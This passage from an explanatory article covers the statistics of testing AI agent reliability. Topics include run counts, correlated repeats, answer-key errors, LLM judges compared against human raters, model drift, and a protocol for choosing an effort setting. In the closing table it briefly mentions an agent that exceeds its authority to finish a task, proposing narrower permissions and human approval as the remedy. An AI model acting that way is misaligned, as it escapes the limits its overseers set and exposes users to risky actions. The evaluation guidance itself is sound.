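Testing a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 therefore costs about $6,000 for one effort setting. Each setting needs its own test, because a result at high effort doesn't show how the system behaves at low effort. Testing five settings to this standard would cost about $30,000, so it makes sense to use a smaller test to choose a setting and run the large test only on that one.

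A good system can easily fail the large test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. A company that expects an occasional failure should plan a longer test that allows one or two.

The company also has to set the number of runs and the pass mark in advance. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, but a 23% chance of passing at least once if the company repeats the test five times. If the company changes the system after a failure, the earlier clean runs no longer count in full, because they came from a different version.

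A large difference between two settings takes fewer runs to detect than a small one. By the usual formula, a tester needs about 200 independent runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 90%. Detecting a rise from 90% to 93% takes about 1,350 per setting. Running both settings on the same tasks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because hard tasks then affect both equally.

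### What weakens the evidence

Runs often share causes of failure. Suppose a company tests 300 tasks ten times each and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. If the system always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information, and the test supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. More generally, if each of the $N/m$ tasks is run $m$ times and outcomes on the same task have correlation $\rho$, the number of independent runs is effectively

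$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten runs per task and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between runs of the same task, 3,000 runs give about as much information as 545 independent runs. A test without failures provides no way to estimate $\rho$, so it is more cautious to use the runs on new tasks than on repeats. Repeats are still the right way to measure consistency.

The same problem affects published benchmarks, where a score is a less certain guide to other questions of the same kind than to the ones chosen. In *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that common analyses conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. NIST analyzed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks using statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty. It found that this approach measures uncertainty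 more efficiently than existing methods that don't use such models.

Errors in an answer key can make a strict reliability claim impossible to test. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless system will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 runs. People therefore have to check every recorded failure. They should also check a random sample of the passes, because a faulty key or test can accept bad answers too.

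Many testers use a language model as the judge, but a model can be consistent without being right. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They ran 12 reasonable versions of the task three times each, varying details such as whether tweets were shown singly or in groups of six. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between versions of the task, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human raters.

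The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version of the task. The models' confidence did not solve this problem, because it tracked their own repeated answers more closely than it tracked human labels. Identifying hate speech requires judgement, so model judges may be more consistent on factual questions, such as whether an agent issued the correct refund. Still, the study shows that checking whether a judge repeats its verdict is a poor test of its quality. It is better to compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts.

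A judge that misses failures weakens any claim about the system's reliability. For example, 2,995 runs with no recorded failures support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if the judge catches every failure, but only below 1 in 500 if it catches half of them.

Even a sound result can go out of date, because the provider may change the model, its filters or the way it routes requests, and the company may change its prompt or documents. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. NIST sees a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use.

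Suppose a company runs the same 200 tasks every week on a system that normally succeeds 95% of the time, and investigates whenever it sees 17 or more failures. It will have about a 79% chance of noticing a drop to 90% in the first week, with a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. At $2 a run, this costs $400 a week. The test would almost never detect a rise in serious failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, so the company also has to record and investigate incidents in real use.

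### A protocol for choosing an effort setting

The following protocol combines this advice. It is a proposal, and the numbers suit a company whose runs cost about $2 each.

1. **Write the claim first.** Name the users, define one task, and say what counts as a minor or a serious failure. Decide whether declining to answer is acceptable. Set stricter limits if the agent will act without review.
2. **Collect about 200 recent tasks** in the proportions in which users bring them, and have people check the reference answers. Keep rare and dangerous cases in a separate set, for finding faults.
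3. **Hold everything but effort fixed.** That includes the model version, prompt, tools, memory settings, judge and spending limit. The limit must be high enough for long reasoning to finish, or the test will confuse thinking badly with running out of tokens. Alternate between the settings during the same days, so that a provider's update affects all of them.
4. **Vary only the effort.** Try the lowest plausible setting, the default and a high one, with three runs per task at each. This takes 1,800 runs and costs about $3,600 if the average stays at $2. Then repeat some tasks with users' own alternative wordings.
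5. **Record what the user would receive.** For each run, note whether the delivered answer was right, whether the agent declined or failed to finish, its stated confidence, any broken rules, and its tokens, dollars and seconds. Keep the results for each task as well as the average.
6. **Reject any setting that breaks too many rules,** then choose the one with the lowest total cost, counting the loss from undetected errors as well as the bill.

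If no setting is good enough, the pattern of failures suggests what else to buy.

| What the repeated runs show | What to pay for |
|---|---|
| Some kinds of task fail at low effort but succeed steadily at high effort | More effort, for those tasks only |
| Tasks succeed on some runs, and a test can recognise a right answer | A verifier and a few retries |
| The verifier accepts wrong answers | A better verifier, before more attempts |
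| Tasks fail at every setting because a fact or document is missing | Search, and an instruction to say when the evidence is insufficient |
| The agent exceeds its authority in order to finish | Narrower permissions and a person's approval for risky actions |
| Costly errors remain, and neither a test nor stated confidence identifies them | Human review, or a stronger model if that costs less |

After each purchase, the company should rerun the same tasks with nothing else changed. It should then test the final choice on new tasks, because the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true success rate. If five settings each have a true success rate of 90% and are tested independently on 200 runs each, the best score will average about 92.5%. The company should run the 3,000-run test at this point if the claim requires it, and repeat the smaller test whenever the model, the prompt,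 the judge or the users' work changes.
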